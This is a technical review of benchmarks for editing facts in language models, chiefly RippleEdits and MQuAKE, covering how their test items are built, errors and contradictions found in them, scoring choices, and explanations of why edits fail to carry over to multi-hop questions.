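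On popular facts, MEMIT averages 49.6 across six tests, but it scores 100 on two of them and averages 24.4 on the other four. The preservation score ranges from 20 to 100, probably because so few queries remained after filtering, yet it counts as much toward the average as either composition test.

Aliasing was generally the easiest test, with scores of at least 86.8 for every model and method. The informal trials on LessWrong described earlier had suggested that edits often fail to carry over when a prompt refers to the subject in another way, but Wikidata's aliases are often close to the original name. For example, "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince", unlike a description such as "the singer of *Purple Rain*".

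Logical generalization depended heavily on the subset. ROME scored 53.8 on GPT-J for random facts and 5.5 for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects are more severe because more facts depend on them. But the subsets also contain different mixes of relations, and the filter kept about 34 percent of GPT-J's queries for random facts, compared with 76 percent for popular ones. The remaining random queries may have been unusually easy.

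No method was best at everything. Averaged over the three subsets on GPT-2 XL, the scores were:

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

ROME and MEMIT did about as well on the second kind of composition as on the first, so the missing subject name did not particularly hurt them. The low relation specificity scores point to a different weakness, since the model got more than 60 percent of these queries wrong after the edit, though it had answered them correctly before.

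In most failures, the edited model gave neither the correct answer nor its original one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failed queries for each of several combinations of model and editing method. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA edited with ROME, 20.5 percent of the failures repeated the original answer, 45 percent were responses such as "unknown", and 34.5 percent gave a wrong object or unrelated text.

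### Stating the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues used in-context editing as a simple baseline, putting a sentence such as "Imagine that the mother of Prince would have been..." before each query. Averaged across the subsets, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. On random facts, LLaMA scored 82.5 with the sentence and 48.7 after a ROME edit.

In-context editing did not score higher on every test. On Compositionality I with recent facts, GPT-NeoX scored 54.3 with ROME and 29.0 with in-context editing.

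The method also depends on the model's ability to use what is in its prompt. Cohen and colleagues report no in-context results for GPT-2 or GPT-J because at most 20 percent of the edits in each subset were testable. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, later tested GPT-J and Vicuna-7B, a LLaMA model with further training on conversations, mainly on the popular subset:

| Method | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
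|---|---|---|
| ROME | 48.4 | 68.7 |
| MEMIT | 50.2 | 59.3 |
| New fact in the prompt | 26.1 | 82.0 |
| New fact and "Think step by step" | 30.2 | 43.2 |
| New fact and worked examples (RippleCoT) | 47.5 | 89.8 |

On GPT-J, stating the new fact was much less effective than changing the weights. On Vicuna-7B, it was more effective, but telling the model to think step by step cut its score almost in half.

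RippleCoT adds five worked examples to the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, reasoning and an answer. In one, the new fact is that the actress Ellie Kemper is a citizen of Croatia, and the question is about her country's head of state. The reasoning goes from Kemper to Croatia and then to Zoran Milanović. The examples come from MQuAKE, which tests longer chains of facts, so they probably help most with RippleEdits' composition tests.

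Logical generalization remained difficult even for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the largest model that Cohen and colleagues tested. When the prompt contained the new fact, GPT-3 scored 100 on aliasing in all three subsets, but its logical generalization scores were 33.3 for recent facts, 69.0 for random ones and 31.0 for popular ones.

Cohen and colleagues compared responses to 100 of these queries. GPT-3 declined to answer 49 percent, and LLaMA declined 28 percent. The scoring counts "unknown" as a failure, which is fair only if the edit determines the answer.

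### When an edit doesn't determine its consequences

The query about Prince's mother shows the problem. Cohen and colleagues use it to illustrate relation specificity, so a new sibling should leave her unchanged. But to illustrate their rules, they give one that derives a person's mother from a sibling's:

(s, sibling, s′) and (s′, mother, z) → (s, mother, z)

Under this rule, the edit makes Carminowe's mother the mother of Prince as well. The rule also makes "mother" depend on "sibling", and the procedure excludes relations that depend on "sibling" from the specificity test. The two passages therefore imply opposite answers to the same query.

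The edit itself is compatible with at least three situations:

- Carminowe and Prince are both children of Prince's mother, so the model should change its answer about Carminowe's mother.
- They are both children of Carminowe's mother, so it should change its answer about Prince's. Tyka Nelson would then need a new mother too, or she would become at most a half-sister.
- They are half-siblings with the same father, so neither mother changes.

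*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same ambiguity for fathers. If an edit makes A and B siblings, B's father may have adopted A, or A's father may have adopted B. Either update is reasonable, but the two contradict each other.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both citizens of some third country, so it is unclear what probability the model should give to Obama being American. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but they disagree about how to measure similarity.

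An editing method typically receives only a prompt and an answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", whereas a person who hears surprising news can usually consider its source and the circumstances.

Other consequences are likely but not certain. Cohen and colleagues expect that if the soccer player Lionel Messi changes teams, his country of residence will change too, but a player can live across a border from his club. After such an edit, a model should change the probability it gives the consequence, which a test with one right answer can't measure. The right probability is also hard to determine. In an example from Hase and colleagues, scientists find that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. This should affect how likely the animal is to be venomous, but even experts could reasonably disagree about the probability.

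*EVEDIT* (2024) supplies the missing context. It starts with CounterFact edits and has a GPT model describe an event that would make each one true. The description indicates which existing facts to hold fixed when working out the consequences. For Prince, a description of his adoption by Carminowe's parents would settle much of the uncertainty about his family. The benchmark also includes questions that the description leaves open, for which the correct answer is "I don't know". RippleEdits would count that response as a failure.

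The problem affects only part of RippleEdits. Carminowe's sibling is Prince in each of the three situations above, and Prince Roger Nelson is the same man as Prince. A model that fails queries based on these facts has made a real error. The logical generalization score combines such queries with ones like the query about Prince's mother, so a low score doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

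### Failures when the consequences are known

Hase and colleagues also built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right response to an edit. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata, but set their own rules for how some facts depended on others. For example, where a person was educated affected their likely occupation. They then trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of text about this world.

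For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. It calculates the probability of an occupation by considering each possible place of education:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school), summed over all schools

Here is an example with invented numbers. After an edit, the Bayesian model gives the new school a probability of 95 percent and the old one 5 percent. If 60 percent of the new school's graduates and 10 percent of the old school's are politicians, the probability that the person is a politician is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 57.5 percent.

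Hase and colleagues edited the language model with LoRA, a restricted form of fine-tuning. The model learned the edited facts almost perfectly. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model's accuracy on such questions fell from 97 percent before the edit to 1 percent afterward. For example, one edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change.

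Ambiguity can't explain these failures, because the Bayesian model gave a definite answer for each one. But the experiment used one editing method on a very small model, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

Another explanation concerns the way training changes a model's weights. The gradient of a fact is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that fact more probable. If an edited fact has the gradient g and a related fact has the gradient h, a small training step of size η on the first changes the log-probability of the second by about

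η (g · h)

When the gradients point in similar directions, learning one fact also helps the model learn the other. When they are at right angles, the second fact hardly changes, however closely logic connects the two. A measure from 2024 called GradSim, which Dong and colleagues cite as an analysis of helpful ripple effects, is the similarity between the two gradients:

GradSim = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

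Very low GradSim values often accompanied edits that did not carry over to negated statements or other languages, or that spread too far. This fits the idea that a change spreads according to how the model encodes facts rather than the rules that connect them. But the evidence is only a correlation, and the argument about small steps applies less directly to ROME and MEMIT, which calculate their final weight changes with a formula. GradSim also can't show whether a related fact ought to change.

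### Inserting the consequences as further edits

Dong and colleagues' method, ChainEdit, doesn't wait for an edit to spread. It works out some of the consequences first and inserts them along with the original fact:

1. It searches Wikidata for paths that often connect the same two entities as a given relation. A person's mother, for example, is often the spouse of that person's father. The search produced 3,120 candidate rules.
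2. It asks a language model how generally each rule holds and keeps those rated "true" or "usually true". In the comparison of ways to choose rules, the filtered set contained about 180.
3. When an edit matches a rule, it asks the model for the missing fact. If Alice's father becomes Carol, and the model gives Mary as Carol's spouse, then Alice's mother should become Mary.
4. It makes both edits together.

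On the popular subset of RippleEdits, this roughly tripled most of the logical generalization scores:

| Model and editor | Logical generalization, editor alone | With ChainEdit | Original edit succeeds, editor alone | With ChainEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 18.6 | 58.7 | 99.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT-Merge | 19.3 | 61.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | 23.7 | 65.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
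| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MEMIT | 22.1 | 55.8 | 99.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MEMIT-Merge | 22.3 | 61.5 | 99.0 | 96.6 |

MEMIT lost about 10 points of reliability because ChainEdit often makes several edits to the same subject, which MEMIT handles poorly. MEMIT-Merge, a version designed for such edits, avoided most of the loss.

The gain doesn't mean the models became much better at reasoning from edited facts. With MEMIT on Llama 3, the combined score for the two composition tests rose only from 34.3 to 37.4. ChainEdit mainly helps with consequences its rules cover, and Dong and colleagues looked for rules about the relations in RippleEdits. The logical generalization score therefore partly reflects how well ChainEdit's rules match those behind the RippleEdits tests. ChainEdit also doesn't settle the ambiguity about siblings, because its rules can represent both possible updates but a user or another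 program has to choose between them.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether the models simply lacked the connecting facts, by stating those facts in the prompt. For Llama 3 edited with MEMIT-Merge alone, the composition score more than doubled, from 33.2 to 68.4, but logical generalization rose only from 19.3 to 33.1. Failure to recall a connecting fact seems to explain much of the difficulty with composition, but less of the difficulty with logical generalization. There, the model also has to apply a rule not stated in the query, and the expected answer is sometimes debatable.

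Preservation appears as "Forgetfulness" in the released dataset, but a high score still means that the model kept the other correct answers.

### Missing and distant facts

RippleEdits takes its expected answers from Wikidata, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may be incomplete or out of date. If Wikidata doesn't list one of Prince's siblings, for example, a model that correctly names that person fails the preservation test. Similarly, if an edit gives someone a new university and a query tests which city that person studied in, a model can use the edit correctly but be marked wrong because it learned a different location for the university than Wikidata records. Cohen and colleagues suggest taking connecting facts, such as the university's location, from the model itself, and Dong and colleagues later did so in one version of the dataset.

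The two-step limit excludes longer chains, which MQuAKE tests, and facts with no close connection to the edit. Changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but RippleEdits has no query to check this. Cohen and colleagues explain that such a test would be hard to build because there are many distant facts and no clear way to determine automatically which should change.

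An edit could damage those facts. Wang and colleagues describe a ripple effect in a model's internal representations that is hard to detect and can make the model perform worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, argue that most editing datasets cover too few fields and too few kinds of ripple effect, and offer a benchmark that covers a wider range of fields.

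## MQuAKE: testing chains of facts, and the errors found in it

MQuAKE (Multi-hop Question Answering for Knowledge Editing) tests whether a model can use an edited fact in a chain of up to four facts. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that edited models could usually state a new fact but rarely answer a question that depended on it. Other researchers later found errors in the benchmark. In its most widely used set, about a third of the 3,000 cases have an expected answer that another case's edit contradicts. This distorts scores when researchers make many edits at once, but it can't explain the failures when they edit one case at a time.

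### Building the chains

In a chain, the object of each fact is the subject of the next:

(s₁, r₁, o₁), (o₁, r₂, o₂), (o₂, r₃, o₃) ...

A multi-hop question names only the first subject and asks for the last object. "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has two hops, one from the United Kingdom to its prime minister and one from the prime minister to their spouse.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues built their chains in four steps:

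1. They chose 37 common Wikidata relations by hand and kept the most common 20 percent of entities, judged by links in Wikipedia articles.
2. They collected chains of two, three or four facts and applied rules to avoid unnatural questions. A chain couldn't loop or use the same relation twice, for example, and a country could be the object only in the last two facts.
3. They dropped any chain containing a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall.
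4. They gave ChatGPT each chain with the intermediate entities replaced by x1, x2 and so on, and asked for three wordings of the question.

One four-hop chain goes from watchOS to its developer (Apple), the developer's chief executive (Tim Cook), his country of citizenship (the United States) and its capital (Washington, D.C.). ChatGPT turned this chain into a question about the capital of the country that the chief executive of watchOS's developer is a citizen of. Few people would ask that, but answering it requires all four facts.

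The rule about countries probably makes some answers easier to guess. The paper's three sample four-hop chains end in a capital, a language and a continent, and there are only a few continents. This may be why unedited GPT-J did better on four-hop questions (52.4 percent) than on two-hop ones (39.5 percent) when it wrote out its reasoning.

### From Emeryville to Beijing

MQuAKE-CF, the counterfactual part of the benchmark, changes one, some or all of the facts in a chain. One case starts with the film *WALL-E* and asks which city its creator's employer is headquartered in.

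| Step | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of *WALL-E* | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| That person's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

One edit makes James Watt, the 18th-century engineer, the creator of *WALL-E*. Wikidata lists the University of Glasgow as one of his employers, so the employer in the chain changes to that university without a separate edit. The other edit then changes the university's location from Glasgow to Beijing.

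A model that used only the first edit would answer Glasgow, while one that used only the second would still answer Emeryville, because Pixar hasn't moved. The wrong answer gives some indication of where the reasoning failed, but the published score records only whether the model answered Beijing.

Like CounterFact, MQuAKE-CF draws each false target from objects of the same relation, but it adds two conditions:

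- **The chain must continue.** James Watt qualifies because Wikidata has an employer for him. GPT-J must also recall the unedited facts in the new chain, which avoids a problem in RippleEdits, where a model may have learned little about a randomly chosen object.
- **The final answer must change.** If an edit replaced one American author with another, a question about the continent of the author's country would keep the same answer, so Zhong, Wu and colleagues would discard the edit.

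Because of the second condition, a model can't pass by ignoring the edits and giving the old answer. But the condition also leaves MQuAKE-CF with no questions whose answers should stay the same, so the benchmark has no counterpart to CounterFact's neighborhood prompts.

The full dataset has 9,218 cases: 4,879 with two hops, 2,535 with three and 1,804 with four. Zhong, Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on 3,000 of them, and most later work uses the same subset.

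### Real changes in office

MQuAKE-T, the temporal part, replaces invented edits with real ones. Zhong, Wu and colleagues compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 to find facts that had changed. Most of the differences were only changes in how Wikidata classifies things. The *Encyclopédie*, for example, had changed from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work".

They therefore kept six relations, such as a country's head of government, in which a change usually reflects a real event. One edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, which also changes the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse. Sunak left office in 2024, so this edit is now out of date.

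MQuAKE-T has 1,868 cases, each with one edit. All but two have chains of two or three facts. The edits all concern who holds a position, so the set provides little evidence of how editors handle other kinds of real-world change.

### Recalling a fact and using it

In September 2024, Zhong, Wu and colleagues replaced the 3,000-case subset to fix contradictions between cases. These are their corrected results for GPT-J, in percent, with the edits for one case at a time:

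| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Cases with every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions with written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| FT-L | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After a ROME edit, GPT-J could recall every fact in the new chain in 84.6 percent of cases, but it answered only 7.4 percent of the multi-hop questions. MQuAKE includes only chains whose original facts the unedited model could all recall, yet even that model answered only 40.5 percent of the questions. The fall from 40.5 to 7.4 percent is therefore a better measure of the damage from editing than the gap between 84.6 and 7.4 percent.

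Even 7.4 percent may overstate what ROME achieved. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) scored unedited GPT-J against the new answers and found that it already gave 7.7 percent of them. They seem to have used the 3,000 cases from before the repair, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, the figures suggest that without written-out reasoning, ROME and MEMIT did little better than the unedited model.

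To get written-out reasoning, Zhong, Wu and colleagues showed the model examples that state each intermediate fact before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). This raised ROME's score to 19.9 percent, and most of its correct answers were on two-hop chains:

| Chain length | Unedited GPT-J | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 39.5 | 37.3 | 23.3 |
| Three hops | 31.1 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Four hops | 52.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 |

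On two-hop questions, ROME came within about two points of the unedited model. Zhong, Wu and colleagues say that editors "fail catastrophically" on multi-hop questions even with written-out reasoning, but for ROME this is much truer of three- and four-hop questions. Longer chains also tend to contain more edits, so length isn't the only cause of the failures. ROME scored 23.7 percent on cases with one edit and 5.0 percent on cases with four.

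Vicuna-7B showed a similar pattern. After editing with ROME, it recalled 99.7 percent of the edited facts but correctly answered only 6.9 percent of the multi-hop questions, or 12.1 percent when it wrote out its reasoning.

The real updates in MQuAKE-T were no easier for ROME. After ROME's edits, GPT-J recalled all of the edited facts but answered 0.3 percent of the multi-hop questions, or 11.3 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. MEND did much better, at 16.0 and 38.2 percent, but still scored below the unedited model, at 34.3 and 46.8 percent. Zhong, Wu and colleagues suggest that MEND may be especially good at editing certain relations, such as head of state. The unedited model had an advantage on this test because the scoring accepted earlier officeholders as correct answers for it.

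### MeLLo: keeping the edits in a separate memory

Zhong, Wu and colleagues also proposed MeLLo (Memory-based Editing for Large Language Models), which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores each edit as a sentence in a searchable memory and has the model answer one hop at a time.

In the paper's example, the model must name the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen. The model first names her spouse, Jared Kushner. MeLLo then searches the memory and finds a sentence about David Cameron's marriage, which doesn't contradict Kushner, so the model keeps its answer. Next, the model gives Kushner's country as the United States, but the memory contains an edit that makes him a citizen of Canada. The model switches to Canada and answers Ottawa.

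MeLLo scored 38.9 percent on GPT-J, close to the unedited model's score, when its memory held one case's edits. Its score fell to 14.2 percent when the memory held the edits for all 3,000 cases, compared with 5.4 percent for MEMIT. On GPT-3.5, a stronger model, MeLLo's score fell from 52.1 to 30.9 percent as the memory grew.

Part of the difficulty is finding the right sentences. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo found every edit a case needed 88.1 percent of the time when the memory held only that case's edits, but 59.7 percent of the time when it held the edits for all cases. When MeLLo found every edit needed, the model answered 73.1 percent of the questions correctly.

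### Cases that contradict each other

The original 3,000 cases can conflict when many are edited at once, because one case's edit may change a fact that should stay the same in another. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports 998 cases affected in this way when all 3,000 are edited.

Two cases about Finland show how this happens:

- One case asks who created the official language of the city where the politician Matti Vanhanen worked. Its edit changes Helsinki's official language from Finnish to Black Speech, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien, so the expected answer is Tolkien.
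- Another asks who created the official language of the city where the game company Housemarque has its headquarters. Its edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the expected answer is Shakespeare.

Both chains pass through Helsinki, so a model that applies every edit should also answer "Tolkien" to the question about Housemarque, but the dataset marks that answer wrong.

Only three cases in the subset contain directly conflicting edits. One makes Nintendo the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang and the other two make it Fiat, so no model can satisfy all three.

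The number of contradicted cases depends on how many cases a researcher edits together:

| Cases edited together | Contradicted by another case's edit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 14 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 265 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 619 | 31% |
| 3,000 | 998 | 33% |

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, had already counted 998 cases that are contradicted when all 3,000 are edited together. They removed these to make MQuAKE-2002, and also made MQuAKE-Hard, which has 429 cases with four edits each. They describe MQuAKE-Hard as excluding the 3,000-case subset, but the full dataset has only 436 cases with four edits, and 268 of those are in the subset, so MQuAKE-Hard and the subset must overlap heavily.

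The audit also found that with only 100 cases edited, 67 percent of the 3,000 cases and 76 percent of MQuAKE-T contained contradictions, nearly all of them in unedited cases. For example, one edit makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States. The answer to an unedited question about which continent his country is in is still listed as Asia, although a model that had learned the edit should answer North America.

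The original protocol tests only the edited cases, so the 67 and 76 percent figures don't apply to its published scores. They matter to anyone who uses the remaining cases to check for side effects. Zhong, Lu and colleagues argue that researchers should run this check, because an editor could otherwise do well on edited facts while ruining the model's answers about everything else.

### Questions with a missing link

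In 672 of the original 3,000 cases, none of ChatGPT's three questions includes every link in the chain. One chain goes from Albert Mohler, an American theologian, to his employer and then to the employer's religion. But the questions are only about Mohler's own religion, such as "Which religion does Albert Mohler follow?"

This mistake may not matter before an edit, since a theologian and his employer often share a religion. But if an edit gives Mohler a new employer, the expected answer changes to the new employer's religion, and nothing in the question indicates that his employer matters. Asking the question in three ways doesn't help when all three leave out this link.

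The original paper's examples include a similar mistake. One of the three questions for the watchOS chain asks which city Apple's chief executive is a citizen of, leaving out the step from a country to its capital.

The figure of 672 is approximate. The auditors listed synonyms for each relation and flagged any question that contained none of them. They acknowledge that their lists were incomplete, so some flagged questions may express the relation in words that weren't listed.

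### What the repair fixed

The September 2024 repair removed the contradictions between edited cases, including the one about the Ford Mustang. According to the audit, the repaired subset still has 633 cases with a missing link and 17 duplicates. It also has 729 four-hop cases, down from 1,000.

The missing links affect even the tests with one case edited at a time, so they could have lowered ROME's score of 7.4 percent. But they can't account for most of the failures. Even if ROME had failed all 633 affected cases, leaving them out would raise its score only to 9.4 percent, and its score with written-out reasoning from 19.9 to about 25 percent.

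The errors matter much more for methods that use many edits successfully. Zhong, Lu and colleagues measured this with GWalk, their memory-based method, on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The scores below include edited and unedited cases.

| Errors fixed | 100 cases edited | 3,000 cases edited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 39.6 |
| Contradictions between edited cases | 46.8 | 71.4 |
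| Contradictions between edited and unedited cases | 71.2 | 39.9 |
| Missing links | 49.3 | 45.1 |
| All of these | 76.8 | 71.5 |

With all 3,000 cases edited, fixing the contradictions raised GWalk's score by about 32 points, a surprisingly large gain given that only 33 percent of the cases had contradictions. If scores on the other cases stayed the same, GWalk must have answered at least 95 percent of the repaired cases correctly, but only about 59 percent of the rest. The fix may therefore have made the questions easier in some other way.

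To fix the contradictions without discarding cases, the auditors use dynamic masking, which hides any conflicting edits in the memory while the model answers a question. This doesn't work for ROME or MEMIT, because researchers can't temporarily remove one edit from a set of changed weights. For those methods, the auditors selected 6,334 cases from the full dataset that don't contradict one another even when all are edited. They also had a large Llama model rewrite every question to restore the missing links.

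### Earlier methods on the repaired data

GWalk stores edits as triples and matches the subject before the relation. MeLLo compares whole sentences, so it can retrieve an edit about the wrong subject. When one question required the name of Twitter's chief executive, MeLLo retrieved an edit about CBS's chief executive, while GWalk retrieved the edit about Twitter.

These are the scores with all 3,000 repaired cases edited:

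| Model | MeLLo | DeepEdit | GWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 6.8 | below 1 | 66.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.9 | below 1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3 | 12.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.1 | 5.4 | 66.7 |

DeepEdit, the method that Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced with their new benchmarks, also keeps edits in a memory. It checks each reasoning step against a set of rules, such as that the step must be relevant to the question. The auditors attribute the scores below 1 mainly to models that failed to follow the format of the examples in the prompt. Those scores therefore reflect how well a method's prompts suit a model more than how well the method handles edits. The auditors designed GWalk, so a comparison by another group would be stronger evidence of its lead.

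Repairing the data made little difference to weaker methods, since they fail most questions even with better answer labels. On Vicuna with 1,000 cases edited, MeLLo scored 14.4 percent on the original data and 14.6 percent on the repaired data, while GWalk rose from 36.1 to 57.4 percent.

Methods that change the weights still did badly. On the 6,334 consistent cases, MEND scored between 7 and 13 percent on three models, and ROME scored below 1 percent with 100 or more cases edited. When only 100 were edited, nearly all of the tested cases were unedited, so ROME must have destroyed most of the model's ability to answer ordinary questions too. ROME's designers intended it for single edits, and this result doesn't show how well it handles those.

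Researchers still use the original cases. Simon and Ewetz (2025), in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, tested five methods on the original 3,000 cases and on MQuAKE-2002. On GPT-J, DeepEdit scored 19.0 percent on the original set and 27.2 percent on MQuAKE-2002. Their method, CHECK, scored 42.3 and 56.6 percent. Some of the increase may come from shorter chains, since removing the contradicted cases lowered the average length from 3.0 hops to 2.7.

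Repeated use of one benchmark can also favor methods designed around it. The auditors note that one method, PokeMQA, trains some of its components on the MQuAKE-CF cases outside the 3,000-case subset. The training and test questions use the same 37 relations, so the method may score lower on other kinds of fact.

### Why edits fail on later hops

Zhang, Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on where a model looks up each fact. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and ROME and MEMIT usually change fairly early ones. These edits take effect when the model reads the subject's name, but a multi-hop question doesn't name the later subjects.

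If an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, the edited model answers "What is the capital city of Spain?" with Hartford. But it still answers Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. The second question doesn't name Spain, so the model has to infer it, and by then the computation has passed the layers that contain the edit.

To test this account, Zhang, Li and colleagues examined unedited GPT-J as it answered two-hop questions. They used LogitLens, which converts the model's internal state at each layer into word probabilities. At the last word of the question, the intermediate entity (here Spain) was most prominent in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. When the question named the entity directly, the entity had no such peak before the answer.

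They then altered the model's internal state to suppress the intermediate entity. This made the final answer less probable when done around layers 17 to 19, while suppressing an unrelated word had no clear effect. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate entity to find the answer, and that it does so in later layers than those it uses to answer a direct question.

If this is right, an early-layer edit should work when the edited fact comes first in the chain and fail when it comes second. The researchers took about 300 two-hop cases of each kind from MQuAKE and edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J with PMET, a method similar to MEMIT.

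| Position of the edited fact | Unedited model gives the old answer | Edited model gives the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| Second hop | 41.7% | 2.9% |

The very large difference fits their explanation but is harder to reconcile with RippleEdits, where ROME and MEMIT scored about as well on GPT-2 XL when the edited fact came second as when it came first. The two benchmarks have different relations and different ways of filtering questions, but it isn't clear whether that explains the disagreement.

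Writing out the reasoning should help with later hops, because the edit can take effect once the model has written "Spain". This probably explains much of ROME's improvement with chain-of-thought prompts. But the model has to write the correct intermediate fact first, and each additional hop is another chance to make a mistake.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried editing the later layers. Their method, IFMET, makes the usual edit to the early layers, then edits layers 16 to 20 using a two-hop prompt that leads to the edited fact. On a subset of MQuAKE, accuracy rose from 15.9 percent with PMET alone to 28.4 percent. The gain depended on both the later layers and the two-hop prompt. Editing the later layers with an ordinary one-hop prompt gave 17.7 percent, and using the two-hop prompt on the early layers gave 15.1 percent.

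IFMET's two-hop prompts use the same relations as MQuAKE, so some of the gain could come from exposure to similar questions. IFMET also lowered the share of neighborhood prompts answered correctly from 78.6 to 69.9 percent.

### Moving a rank-one edit to other layers

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea by applying ROME to different layers of GPT-J. It used 240 two-hop questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second, and prompted the model to answer directly. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

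| Layers edited | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 |

Single-layer edits work better in early layers for the first fact and in late layers for the second, as expected if the model looks up the facts in that order. An edit to the second fact can fail because the model has already passed the edited layer by the time it identifies the intermediate entity. He, Chen and colleagues call this failure "hopping too late", a term from earlier research on multi-hop questions.

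But even the late edits reach only 10 percent, partly because they depend heavily on wording. When the researchers asked directly for the edited first-hop fact in different words, accuracy was 92.5 percent after an edit to layer 5 and 31.7 percent after an edit to layer 20. ROME relies on a representation of the subject that varies more with the surrounding words in later layers. The average cosine similarity between this representation in the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

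Their remedy, Redundant Editing, puts copies of the same fact into several layers. With six copies, average accuracy rose from 16.1 percent to 31.6 percent. But on 100 CounterFact records, the neighborhood score fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and the model's generated text became much more repetitive.

The neighborhood score is also a reason to doubt that the six copies improved the model's reasoning. When the edited fact comes last in a chain, its new object is the answer to the whole question, so a model that gives that object too readily can answer correctly without linking the two facts. When the edited fact comes first, that object is the wrong answer. On these questions, the six copies scored 23.3 percent, five points lower than a single edit to layer 5.

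He, Chen and colleagues found direct evidence of this tendency in questions where the edited fact comes first. They counted how many the model answered correctly, then prevented it from giving the intermediate answer and counted again. The number rose from 85 to 121 after an edit to layer 5, but only from 121 to 125 for the unedited model. In the additional 36 cases, the correct final answer had been the edited model's next choice after the object inserted by the edit.

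## Deciding which test items count and how answers are scored

Two papers can report very different scores for the same edited model on the same benchmark because they keep different questions or accept different answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the average success rate of six editors fell from 96.8 to 38.5 percent when the model had to write its answers unaided.

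### What the model knew before the edit

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues define CounterFact's scores as averages over all records, whether or not the model gave the correct answer before the edit.

By contrast, Cohen and colleagues filter RippleEdits by whether the edit succeeded and whether the model already knew the facts behind each query. The share of queries that remains varies widely:

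| Model | Recent facts | Random facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 29% | 33% | 71% |
| GPT-J | 33% | 34% | 76% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45% | 46% | 86% |
| LLaMA | 44% | 49% | 87% |
| GPT-3 | 55% | 74% | 94% |

A weak model is therefore tested only on the minority of queries it was best equipped to answer, while GPT-3 is tested on nearly all the queries about popular facts. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's scores rose with model size. If the extra queries used to test larger models are also harder, the filter understates that trend.

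Counting queries only when the edit succeeded creates a further problem, because the set of queries then depends on the editor as well as the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares MEMIT with a version corrected for names that span several tokens. The original often failed to insert such names, so the two versions were scored on different queries. On the facts that both edited successfully, their logical generalization scores were identical, at 33 percent on one model and 50 percent on another.

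For MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues kept only chains of facts that GPT-J could recall. Before any editing, Vicuna-7B recalls every fact in only 62.4 percent of the cases, so when it fails a multi-hop question, it may never have learned one of the facts.

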